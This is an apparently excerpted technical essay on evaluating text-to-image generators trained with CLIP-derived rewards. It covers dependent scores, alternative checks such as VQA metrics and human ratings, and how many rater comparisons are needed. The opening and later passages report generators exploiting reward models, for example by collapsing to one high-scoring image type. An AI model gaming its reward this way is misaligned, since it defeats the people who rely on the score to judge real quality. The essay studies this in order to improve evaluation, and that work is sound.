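When Li and colleagues trained on Aesthetic Score or PickScore without the cosine reward, the generator tended to produce one kind of image that the reward model scored highly, whatever the prompt. Adding the cosine reward prevented this. CLIP similarity can therefore be a sensible safeguard during training, but using it this way makes CLIPScore a less independent check afterwards.

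In 2025 and 2026, developers were still training on one CLIP-derived score and reporting another. DiT-Air and DTO, for example, used HPSv2 as the reward and reported CLIPScore. Most of DTO's extra reward over best-of-10 selection did not carry over to CLIPScore, as in the middle row of the toy optimiser's table. In GLIDE's guidance experiment, however, the CLIP score rose sharply even though it was computed with a different CLIP model from the one used for guidance.

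### When a dependent score is still informative

Training a generator with CLIP may make its images match their prompts better, for example by teaching it to include objects it used to leave out. CLIPScore would then rise because the images had improved, as seems to have happened with the 2021 system trained directly on CLIPScore. DM-GAN likewise stayed ahead when it was evaluated with CLIP instead of the model it had trained on.

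This defence is correct but limited. Using CLIP for both training and evaluation is a reason to doubt the size of a gain, and sometimes its direction, but it is not evidence that the images got worse. The score alone can't show whether they improved, because a real improvement and an exploited error in CLIP can produce the same number.

If two generators have the same text encoder, training data and reward, errors linked to those parts may affect both about equally and largely cancel out when their scores are compared. The original and recaptioned versions of Stable Diffusion are a fairly good example, and R-precision ranked them in the same order as people did. The risk of a misleading comparison is greater when only one system has trained on CLIP (as with DAMSM in the comparison of ControlGAN and DF-GAN) or when generated images are compared with photographs. Even if both generators depend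 on CLIP equally, the comparison may be skewed because one is better at exploiting the same reward.

### Independent checks and what they cost

The available checks differ in how much they share with CLIP and how expensive they are.

| Check | What it shares with CLIP | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another CLIP model | The training method, and often the data or a CLIP-based filter | Very low | Keeps the errors that CLIP models have in common |
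| Preference model | HPS and PickScore started as CLIP, but ImageReward started as BLIP | Very low | Mixes faithfulness with appearance |
| VQA-based metric | Sometimes an image encoder, inside a larger model | Moderate | Has errors of its own, such as accepting misspelled signs |
| People | No components | High | Answers vary with the raters and the instructions |

A CLIP model from a different developer, trained on different data, is a better evaluator than a smaller or larger version of the model used in training. In Dream Fields, grading with LiT instead of the other OpenAI model lowered R-precision by a further 24 to 31 points.

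HPS and PickScore take little more compute than CLIPScore, but both are fine-tuned from CLIP, so each is a poor check on a model trained with the other. ImageReward is a better choice.

A VQA-based metric is usually the most independent automatic option, and it can check a colour or a count that CLIP tends to miss. It needs a larger model, and some versions need several questions per image. Like DAMSM and CLIP, it also loses its independence once developers use it as a reward, as T2I-R1 did with a question-answering model.

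Human ratings don't have to be very numerous when the claimed gain is large. If people prefer the better of two systems with probability p, the number of independent comparisons needed to detect the difference 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{1.96}{(p-0.5)^2}$$

That is about 200 comparisons for a preference of 60% and about 800 for 55%. To check faithfulness, raters should be asked only which image matches the prompt better. The 1,632 comparisons in the TextCraftor study were enough to establish a preference, but finding the reason for it would have required a separate question about the prompt.
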